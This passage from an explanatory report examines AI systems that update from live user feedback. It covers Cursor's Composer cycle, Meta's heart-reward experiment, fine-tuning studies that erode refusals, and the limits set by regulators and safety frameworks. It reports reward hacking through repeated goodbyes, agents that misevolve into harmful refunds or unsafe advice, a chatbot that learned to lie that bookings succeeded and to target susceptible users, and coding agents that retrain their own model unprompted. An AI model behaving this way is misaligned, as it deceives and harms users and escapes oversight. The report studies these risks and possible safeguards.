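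Meta then gave three versions to real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The version trained most strongly on the predicted hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye at every turn when the user had written something unclear. Per million replies, this version received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and produced 20,800 more replies containing "bye". Its average helpfulness score, measured before the live test, was 16% lower than the baseline's.

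Watching for a drop in the reward would not have caught this hack, because the number of hearts kept rising. Staff found it by reading replies, a method that Han and colleagues say does not scale. A version with a third of the weight on hearts gained 9.7% more hearts and lost only 4% in helpfulness, without the repetitive goodbyes. The reward model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data reduced this bias only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

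Programmers have a more practical test than chatbot users because they can see whether code works, but working code can still contain a security flaw that the programmer never notices. If the programmer keeps the edit, a measure of how long edits last will count it as a success, and training will make similar edits more likely. Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour. If an attacker exploits the flaw three weeks later, Cursor could have released 100 more checkpoints by then. The people harmed may be customers of the programmer's company, whose reactions Cursor never records.

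The evaluation gate is a better place to catch such faults. Cursor could give each checkpoint the same programming tasks and scan the resulting code for known types of vulnerability. This wouldn't depend on users noticing the faults, though it would miss any that the scanner can't detect.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent acknowledge a related difficulty in *Echo*, which trains a code-completion model on what programmers finally write in place of its suggestions. They warn that the final version may be a quick workaround the programmer never meant to keep. Their method follows sessions of minutes to hours, and they consider it a significant unsolved problem to trace outcomes that appear days or weeks later to the suggestions that contributed to them.

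### Longer tasks and slower feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. They think user feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

The longer wait for feedback conflicts with the need for on-policy data. By the time an agent finishes an eight-hour task, one or two newer checkpoints will have replaced the one it started on. Cursor can wait for the results before updating, which lengthens the update interval, or train on feedback about an outdated version. Its engineers say training on such data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A fault that affects only long tasks would also take longer to detect, whatever the update interval.

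A judgment of the whole result also gives little guidance about individual steps. Malde (2026), in *Scaling up Continual Learning*, compares this to a teacher returning an essay marked 87/100 without comments. Developers can run the same task several times in a simulation and compare the attempts, but a live conversation allows only one attempt. Feng points out that the record of that conversation can't show how the customer would have responded to a different answer.

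Users may also check less of the work. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a redesigned product that runs agents in parallel. Smith considers verification the growing bottleneck in software development. If programmers accept edits because they have no time to check them, acceptance is weaker evidence to Cursor that the edits were good.

### After SpaceX bought Cursor

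Cursor began a training partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, in April 2026. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, but Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it kept the agent harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

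Cursor's published training methods had already shifted towards separate, named releases. The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*). Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it about how developers and agents work together. The model learned from people's use of the product, but in one large training run before release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes reinforcement learning on prepared tasks and the company's widest set of safety tests before deployment. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* reports a longer training run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

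None of these announcements mentions updates from live feedback. When the sale closed, Cursor emphasised its access to more computing power, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* noted that the company made no product commitment beyond Grok 4.6. In July, Cursor had said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. It did not say whether it would update them every five hours, so it is unclear whether the cycle described in March is still running.

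The sale also raised questions about whose data the models learn from. In the weeks before SpaceX introduced a personal agent called Grok Bot in August, engineers at Cursor discovered that confidential data might have reached SpaceX for AI training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. If a system that updates every five hours learned from data it should not have used, rolling it back to remove that data's influence could mean discarding hundreds of later versions.

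### Other companies that train on live feedback

Few companies have published enough detail to compare with Cursor.

| System | Live feedback used | Published timing | Published safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | Accepted and rejected suggestions | New checkpoint every 1.5–2 hours | No evaluation gate described |
| Cursor Composer, 2026 | Edits kept, dissatisfied replies and other reactions | New checkpoint as often as every 5 hours | Evaluation gate, monitoring, A/B test |
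| Meta AI, 2025 | "Love" reactions | 1–2 days of training per version | Helpfulness and safety rewards, a penalty for drift, A/B test |
| Tencent CodeBuddy, 2026 | Code that users finally write | Monthly results, no update interval | Automated filters, benchmarks, A/B tests |

Tencent's system has far less traffic than Tab. Dong and colleagues report just over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, averaging 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. When a programmer requests a completion, software marks the code before and after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves on, then treats whatever is now between the marks as the correct answer. A second language model trims this answer to a suitable length. Filters remove invalid code, passwords, malicious patterns and personal information.

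The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months as engineers improved this process. They used a fixed set of 50,000 examples for the main training, so the result is more evidence for learning from users' corrections than for updating frequently. Because the model imitates finished code, it can't raise its score by avoiding difficult tasks. But it became too cautious when too many training examples had "suggest nothing" as the right answer, so the engineers initially used one of these for every ten others.

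GitHub also revises Copilot's completion models in response to developers' feedback. *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. Counting what programmers keep gives less weight to suggestions they accept and soon delete, but it misses hidden flaws, as Composer's measure does. *RL in Real Life*, by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition, another maker of coding tools, as an early user of live reinforcement learning, but doesn't say how often Cognition updates its models.

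In February 2026, Musk promised weekly improvements to Grok 4.2. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a vendor blog post, took this as a sign of continuous learning, but a company can release weekly updates without training on live use.

Other companies are still building the tools. Ronak Malde's start-up, Trajectory, has early-access customers that include the legal AI company Harvey. Malde calls the current stage "pseudo-continual" because the data come from live use, but the company trains in offline batches and then uploads a new model. Learning immediately from each interaction is still far away, in part because thousands of agents finish their work at different times and the model may have changed by the time it is trained on their results.

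Some researchers doubt that live training is the right goal. Will Brown argued in a July 2026 post (Brown (2026)) that reinforcement learning directly in production works only in narrow settings. He would instead extract tasks from records of live use and build realistic simulations from them. Developers could then repeat each task and test the result before release, though they would again have to simulate the user. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that regular weight updates will be adopted first in products with heavy traffic, valuable work and clear feedback. Tab has all three, but an agent that works alone for hours produces less feedback, and its users may take weeks to discover its mistakes.

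## Experiments on models and agents that change themselves

Companies that train on live feedback publish little about how their models' safety changes from one version to the next. Laboratory experiments provide some of this information, because researchers can test the same model before and after a known amount of training. One chatbot became far more harmful after five training steps on harmful examples. Researchers measured smaller declines in safety after a hundred to several hundred steps on ordinary examples. An agent with a memory changed its behavior after a single badly judged refund.

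### Safety loss from harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) fine-tuned two chatbots on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Each model received 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the most harmful grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Dolly, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

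Llama-2's weights changed once for every 128 examples. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples and Dolly about 15,000, so the runs took roughly 400 and 120 steps. The share of harmful replies rose by an average of 0.04 percentage points per step with Alpaca and 0.10 with Dolly. These rates can't be extrapolated far, because further passes through Alpaca did not necessarily make the models more harmful.

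Training intended to cause harm changes a model much faster. Ten examples of a chatbot obeying harmful requests raised the rate at which Llama-2 obeyed such requests from 0.3% to 50% in five training steps. Another ten examples contained nothing offensive but gave the model a new role as an "absolutely obedient agent". After three steps, Llama-2's replies received the highest harmfulness grade for 54% of requests that addressed it by this role. None of the moderation tools tested had flagged these ten examples. An attacker could feed such examples to a system that learns from live users, though other users' data would dilute them.

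More recent work shows that how much harmless data weakens refusals depends on the kind of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on seven chat models, each fine-tuned three times on each of several datasets, with different random seeds to vary the chance elements of training. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. Median compliance with harmful requests rose by 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Datasets that train a single task mostly changed refusal rates by no more than a few points.

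Full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, did more damage than LoRA and left models complying with 41–84% of harmful requests. Cursor also adjusts all of Composer's weights, so the full fine-tuning figures are the closer comparison in this respect. Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. An operator who tests an update method on one training run can therefore get a different result on the next.

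Researchers disagree about how safe task drills are. In the November 2026 experiments, training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weakened refusals in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23–35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses from the same problems in two other models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Differences in training settings, safety tests or models may explain the conflicting results.

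The number of examples can also be much smaller than in 2023. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety. But *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) explains that in one of these studies, He and colleagues picked examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal computations. A hundred random examples from a live service would probably weaken safety less.

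Live feedback might select risky examples without anyone intending it. *Safety Offset Learning* examines the conditions under which a model starts answering harmful requests after it learns to answer harmless ones it used to refuse. The imaginary coding assistant described earlier learned this kind of lesson from its users' objections. An operator can watch for the side effect by measuring needless and justified refusals separately, since a drop in either could lower the overall refusal rate.

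The models in the November 2026 study could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after their refusals had declined. As the study's title indicates, a simple linear classifier could detect this difference in the models' internal activity. A monitor could in principle use that signal to flag requests the models should have refused.

### Changes through weights, memory, tools and workflow

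In fine-tuning experiments, a researcher chooses the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead studied agents that generate their own lessons. They use the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour.

| What changed | Model | Amount of change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
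| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Self-training on coding problems | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | UI-TARS-7B | Self-training on computer tasks | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Three rounds on 50 coding problems | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Tools | Eight models | One tool, made and then reused | Handles the second task unsafely | No baseline | 65.5% |
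| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 20 rounds of optimisation | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

**Weights.** The first model in the table learned through Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and tries to solve them while software checks the answers. Nothing in the data was explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way on three general sets of harmful requests, and safety fell in all twelve comparisons. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests, the share of safe replies fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. Before this training, 30–36% of the models' replies were already unsafe, so the result is weak evidence about a well-protected chatbot.

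Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps on two 7-billion-weight models, testing them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually. If it fell as much in these runs as in the finished versions of the same models, it fell by an average of 0.02–0.035 percentage points per step. Each test would then show about one more unsafe answer in 400 than the last, the kind of slow decline described earlier.

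**Memory.** The large coding model kept its original weights but received a summary of strategies from its earlier work. It had refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code (99.4%), and with the summary it refused 87 (54.4%). The researchers also added an instruction encouraging the model to use those strategies, so the summary may not account for the whole drop. When they told the model to treat its memories only as a reference and decide independently, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%.

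An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories about what works. In 40 hand-written cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues gave models a record of three successes and three failures. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, but never did so without the record. One medical agent offered a person who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good ratings before.

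In a longer simulation, a customer service agent handled 100 requests and added each customer's rating to its memory. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable until it worsened abruptly at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had refunded a customer without good reason, received a high rating, and then begun to favour refunds. Each check used only ten questions, so the exact timing is uncertain, but there was no gradual decline that a monitor could have followed.

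**Tools.** Agents can write small programs and save them for reuse. Shao and colleagues first gave an agent an ordinary task, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar task with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, because either the saved tool was insecure or the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. The experiment did not compare these agents with ones that wrote a new tool each time, so it shows that reuse is risky but not that agents get worse.

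Agents also adopted other people's programs too readily. When researchers hid malicious code in popular open-source projects and asked six models to package the projects as tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of them. It refused 69% when explicitly told to check for danger.

**Workflow.** An optimisation program rearranged the steps by which a model solved coding problems, keeping whatever raised its score. The winning arrangement had the model write three answers and then choose one, which looks harmless. But suppose a single attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, and the model picks an answer that complies whenever it has one. If the attempts are independent, all three refuse only

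$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. In practice, a model tends to refuse the same requests on each attempt, so this can't be the full explanation. It does show how a workflow can remove most refusals even though the model inside it is no more willing to do harm.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to undo. One Absolute-Zero model gave safe replies 64% of the time at the start, 59.5% after self-improvement, and only 62.75% after subsequent safety training. But freezing only the weights would not have prevented the memory, tool or workflow failures, just as it would not have prevented Claude's declines. A freeze can also fail if agents have access to the training system. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports that coding agents doing routine maintenance sometimes retrain and replace the model they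 run on without being told to.

### Learning to manipulate a small group of users

OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered people in general. A model that knows something about each user can instead learn whom it pays to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. Each round had four steps:

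1. The current model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies from 1 to 10.
2. Software kept the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
3. Training made replies like the good examples more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.
4. The new model replaced the old one for the next round.

In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by gambling, drugs, theft or violence. At first, every simulated user gave high ratings for encouragement. The model initially gave almost entirely appropriate advice, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users. It told a pharmacist that taking medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets was only borrowing. In another setting, a booking tool always failed and the customer couldn't see the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had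 gone through.

Many real users would give a therapist poor ratings for encouraging theft. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only a few of whom were susceptible. The model could recognise these few from notes describing them as gullible or dependent on its advice. Even when they made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly.

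The model could identify susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, half of the users were susceptible and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage people who liked red, and did so faster than before. When users' opening messages were identical, it distinguished susceptible users from the others by what they said next. In that case, it gave harmful replies to 75% of the susceptible users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others.

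Harm confined to a few users barely changes the overall average. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, 2% of its users are susceptible, and a tenth of those users' conversations concern a dangerous temptation. If the model begins to give harmful replies in 80% of those conversations, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.16%. Staff reviewing 500 random replies a day would need about three weeks to detect this, by the closer estimate used earlier. In that time, a system that updates every five hours would release about 100 versions. A reviewer who read only the affected conversations would notice the change within a few replies.

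Standard tests can miss the problem because their questions lack the cues that trigger it. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when every simulated user had been susceptible, and the difference disappeared when 2% were. User ratings are as poor a warning sign here as they were for GPT-4o. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outside testers usually cannot do.

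The researchers tried two remedies. They replaced up to 75% of the training data with examples of safe behaviour, but the therapist model remained about as harmful. Its scores on the standard tests improved, which would have falsely reassured an operator. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model being trained learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which was harder for the second model to recognise.

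The simulated users were instructed to reward harmful replies, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't be used to predict how often a commercial chatbot would learn to manipulate people. It does show that if some users reward bad advice and a model can recognise them, the model can find them without anyone pointing them out.

### From training steps to hours

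A deployed version may contain one training step or thousands. The time a system needs to complete a given amount of training is

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{training steps}}{\text{steps per version}} \times \text{update interval}$$

The table applies this to a five-hour interval, rounding up to whole versions. Cursor's description of Composer gives the interval but not the number of steps per version, so the last two columns cover a wide range.

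| Experiment | Steps | One step per version | 100 steps per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, ten harmful examples | 5 | 25 hours | 5 hours |
| Llama-2, Dolly | About 120 | 25 days | 10 hours |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-training | 200 | 42 days | 10 hours |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | About 400 | 83 days | 20 hours |

If each of the 14 versions released during a three-day detection latency adds one step, harmful replies would increase by 0.5 percentage points at the Alpaca rate and 1.4 at the Dolly rate. If each adds 100 steps, the total would be 1,400, more than in any run in the table, so nobody can estimate the increase by extending those rates.

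If each version included one round of training on user feedback, and the "few" rounds that Williams and colleagues needed were three to five, the same change would take 15 to 25 hours. Collecting enough ratings would not slow it down. Each round trained on 20 of 160 conversations per setting. A service that handles 100,000 requests an hour and receives ratings on 0.1% of replies, the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts, would collect 20 ratings in 12 minutes.

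The other results can't be converted with this formula. The study of the self-trained computer agent doesn't give a step count. A memory changes after each interaction, so how fast it changes depends on traffic. A small shop's agent handling 20 requests a day would take three days to reach the round at which the service agent collapsed, while a shared memory serving 100,000 requests an hour would take about two seconds. Optimising a workflow takes only as long as the automated tests take to run.

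### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

Production training is probably gentler than these experiments. In the 2023 study, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm, and companies with a product to protect have reason to be careful with both. But the safety losses from Alpaca and Dolly reported above occurred at the officially recommended settings for Llama-2. A company can also include safety in what it rewards, as Meta did when it trained on hearts. Most of the fine-tuning runs included no safety training, though adding safety data failed in the therapy experiment, which suggests that this doesn't always work.

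The type of training also differs. Fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches a model to imitate text that another system wrote, whereas Cursor's method adjusts how often a model repeats its own actions. Absolute-Zero, which is closer to Cursor's method, lowered scores on HarmBench by 4.5–7.8 points, while Alpaca lowered scores by a median of 22 points in the 2026 experiments. But the two sets of experiments used different models and tests, so the gap doesn't establish that training a model on its own actions is safer.

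Safety held up in most of the task drills and in some other cases. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each word, complied with 11–22% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, less than the other models. The self-trained computer agent's rate of completing unsafe actions involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%, though there were only about 14 cases of each kind. The service agent behaved steadily for its first 50 rounds, as did the therapist with the 98% of users who did not reward bad advice. These last two examples are less reassuring because a test of typical cases would have missed the problems in both.

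Most experiments stop after a single round of fine-tuning, which makes them an easier test than production in this respect. A system that updates every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year, each trained on data that nobody has read in full. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, caution that a loss of safety after one update doesn't by itself establish drift across many, because later training might repair the damage, leave it unchanged or add to it. They consider it an open question whether protections that hold at one checkpoint survive a long series of different updates. To answer it, researchers would have to train hundreds of successive versions on realistic feedback, with an ordinary safety reward in place, and compare every version with the first.

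## Limits on changes to a tested system

If a model's safety can decline slightly with each update, and nobody can fully retest it every five hours, an operator can restrict the updates so that some of the original test results still hold. Medical device regulators have worked on this problem for years, because makers often want to change a product that regulators have already authorised.

### Plans for changing medical devices

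In the US, the maker of a medical device must generally ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative for AI software, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the current advice, which is not binding.

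A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each change, such as retraining on images from a new model of scanner.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It includes the scores that a new version must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the risks and benefits of each change, and of all the changes together.

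At a 2025 webinar, FDA officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker retrain the software to work faster, as long as the system still finds enough cancers and doesn't raise too many false alarms. A version that runs 20% faster and is otherwise statistically equivalent can go straight into use, but one for a different dose of the imaging drug needs a new review because the plan doesn't cover that change.

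If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order against the maker.

The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device, which makes a slow decline easier to see. Assessing the changes together could also catch a harmful combination like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has been through the process. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the maker checked that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

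Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. The researchers who counted the devices considered this a missed opportunity but could not identify what kept makers from using the plans.

The plans can in principle cover continual learning. The FDA's December 2024 guidance explicitly includes devices whose software changes the model automatically, and officials suggested that makers define boundaries for such updates. But *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, reports that devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that even changes within an authorised plan require controlled validation. This suggests that makers have rarely, if ever, used the plans to let a device learn by itself.

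Cursor's Composer would fit such a plan poorly. FDA officials recommend that a plan include a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. Composer learns whatever earns a reward from that day's users, so its developers could specify the tests in advance but not the changes.

Frequent updates also make a fixed pass mark less reliable. Suppose a plan requires 90% accuracy on 1,000 test cases, and a model's true accuracy has slipped to 89%. The model would still pass about one time in six by luck. A maker that tested a similar version on fresh cases every five hours could expect a pass within a day or two. To prevent this, the plan would have to limit the number of attempts or require a higher score.

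### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, extends the idea of planned changes beyond medicine. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and again after any "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

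Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that keeps learning, or to its performance, doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a provider using the exception has to describe the system's future learning precisely enough for someone to check that the system has stayed within the description.

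Medical devices in Europe must also comply with the older Medical Device Regulation. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* finds that the regulation has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after deployment. Any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment, so makers may lock their models.

China doesn't allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker that retrains a model on new data needs a new registration only if the model's performance differs to a statistically significant degree from that of the last registered version. Whether a difference is significant depends heavily on the number of test cases. If a model is 90% accurate and the maker tests each version on a separate set of 500 cases, a change of less than about 3.7 percentage points would usually not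 be significant. With 50,000 cases per version, a change of 0.4 points would be.

### When AI developers test again

No comparable review applies to most chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers instead publish safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons.

Some early frameworks set numerical triggers for retesting a model. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in training methods. Anthropic's October 2024 policy used a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

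A system that updates every five hours would release about 440 versions in three months and 880 in six. Triggers based on compute would also miss the changes seen in fine-tuning experiments, where five training steps on ten harmful examples made Llama-2 comply with half of harmful requests, because those steps add almost nothing to the compute already spent on the model. The triggers were designed to catch new capabilities, but the most likely change in a system that keeps learning may be the loss of existing restraints.

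Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The scores measure only written promises, so a company could do better or worse in practice. But vague promises make it hard for outsiders to tell whether an updated model should have been tested again.

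California's SB-53 gives these documents some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The law also leaves developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. The fines could discourage precise commitments, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to retest after every 50 updates than a promise to retest "as appropriate".

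### Penalties and caps on divergence

Developers can also build a limit into the training itself. A common method in reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty when the model's replies become too different from those of a reference model:

$$\text{training goal} = \text{average reward} - \beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the new model's probability for each reply, $\pi_0$ gives the reference model's, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used earlier to calculate detection delays. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully achieves this goal, the probability of a reply $y$ with reward $r(y)$ becomes

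$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 10% of the reference model's replies are flattering, and a faulty reward gives them one point more than honest replies. With $\beta = 1$, training raises the flattering share to 23%. If the gap is two points, the share rises to 45%. The penalty slows the change, but a large enough reward can overcome it. Meta used a penalty for drift when it trained a chatbot to earn hearts, and the model still learned to say goodbye too often.

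A cap limits divergence regardless of the reward. *RADE* recommends similar hard limits for severe harms. The operator sets a tolerated probability for each harm and rejects any system more likely than that to cause it, even if the system is more useful overall.

Both methods depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the operator increases $\beta$ to 10, so that one update raises the flattering share only from 10% to 10.9%. If every later update is compared with the original model, the share stays at 10.9% as long as the reward doesn't change. If each update is compared with its predecessor, the share reaches 31% after 14 updates and 77% after 34 updates, which take about a week. Stock market price bands have the same weakness, because their reference price moves with the market.

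A fixed reference also slows useful learning. The operator can move the reference after a full evaluation, but between evaluations the model can learn only as much as the cap allows.

Even a cap with a fixed reference can allow a large change in a few conversations, because $D$ is normally an average over all conversations. A cap of 0.0064 would let the share of harmful replies rise from 1% to about 2.3% for everyone. It would also let the share rise from 1% to 80% in one of every 500 conversations, if nothing else changed. The therapy chatbot that learned to encourage a few susceptible users underwent this concentrated kind of change. An operator could set separate caps for sensitive topics or groups of users, but would have to identify them in advance.

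### A certified region of weights

Penalties like these make a bad update less likely but do not guarantee anything about the result. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that provides a guarantee. It calculates a region around the model's current weights in which every model meets a chosen requirement. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as the weights stay inside the region.

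In symbols, the method looks for a connected region $T$, containing the current weights, such that

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(\theta', x, y)\bigr] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \text{ in } T$$

Here $\theta'$ is any set of weights in the region, $\phi$ measures the error on a question $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the largest average error the operator will accept. The procedure is:

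1. Choose the requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10% on a particular task.
2. Give each weight a range around its current value.
3. Pass these ranges through the network to find the worst result that any combination of weights could produce on each test example.
4. Widen the ranges as far as the requirement allows.
5. During later training, move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

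Suppose a weight of 0.5 can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. With an input of 2, the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the answer is correct whenever the output exceeds 0.7, every weight in the range gives the correct answer. If a second layer then multiplies the result by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the final output lies between 0.72 and 1.32, so the answer is still correct, but the margin is smaller. Calculating these ranges takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

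The test examples are only a sample of what users might ask, so the guarantee needs a margin for chance. If the error on each example lies between 0 and 1, the worst-case error measured on $N$ examples must satisfy

$$\text{measured error} \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/q)}{2N}}$$

where $q$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee is wrong. For 95% confidence with 1,000 examples, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the measured worst case must be at most 6.1% to guarantee 10%. To guarantee that harmful replies stay below 2% when the measured worst case is 1%, an operator would need about 15,000 examples. They must be independent samples from the same distribution as real use, which may itself change.

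With this method, an operator who keeps the test examples can calculate a new region around the latest weights without changing the requirement. Errors therefore can't build up beyond $\delta$ through a series of small steps, as they could under a cap that moves with each version.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers and on software that detects hate speech or judges whether a review is positive. In the language tests, they certified a useful minimum accuracy on the original task while the software learned a new one. Its accuracy on the new task ranged from slightly lower than with ordinary methods to better.

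The language models themselves stayed unchanged. Each model converted text into a fixed list of numbers, and only a single layer that classified those numbers could learn. In the tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the network also learned later tasks only through its last layer. Certifying a whole chatbot would be much harder, because the calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider. The allowed ranges in the early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen.

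A safe region can also leave a model little room to learn. In one test on handwritten digits, a model restricted to its certified region reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to choose which weights could change, accuracy rose to 73%. Without such data, the best result was 39%. An operator could use recent conversations to predict what the model will need to learn next, but this would help least when users start asking about something new.

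The guarantee also covers only the requirement that the operator chose. Suppose a medical chatbot answers 95% of 10,000 test questions correctly, and 100 of the questions concern overdoses. If the requirement is 93% accuracy overall, an update could make the chatbot get all 100 overdose questions wrong and still comply. Adding a separate requirement for overdoses would prevent this, but the region must then satisfy both requirements, which limits learning further. The guarantee would still not cover flattery, which a test of medical accuracy may not measure.

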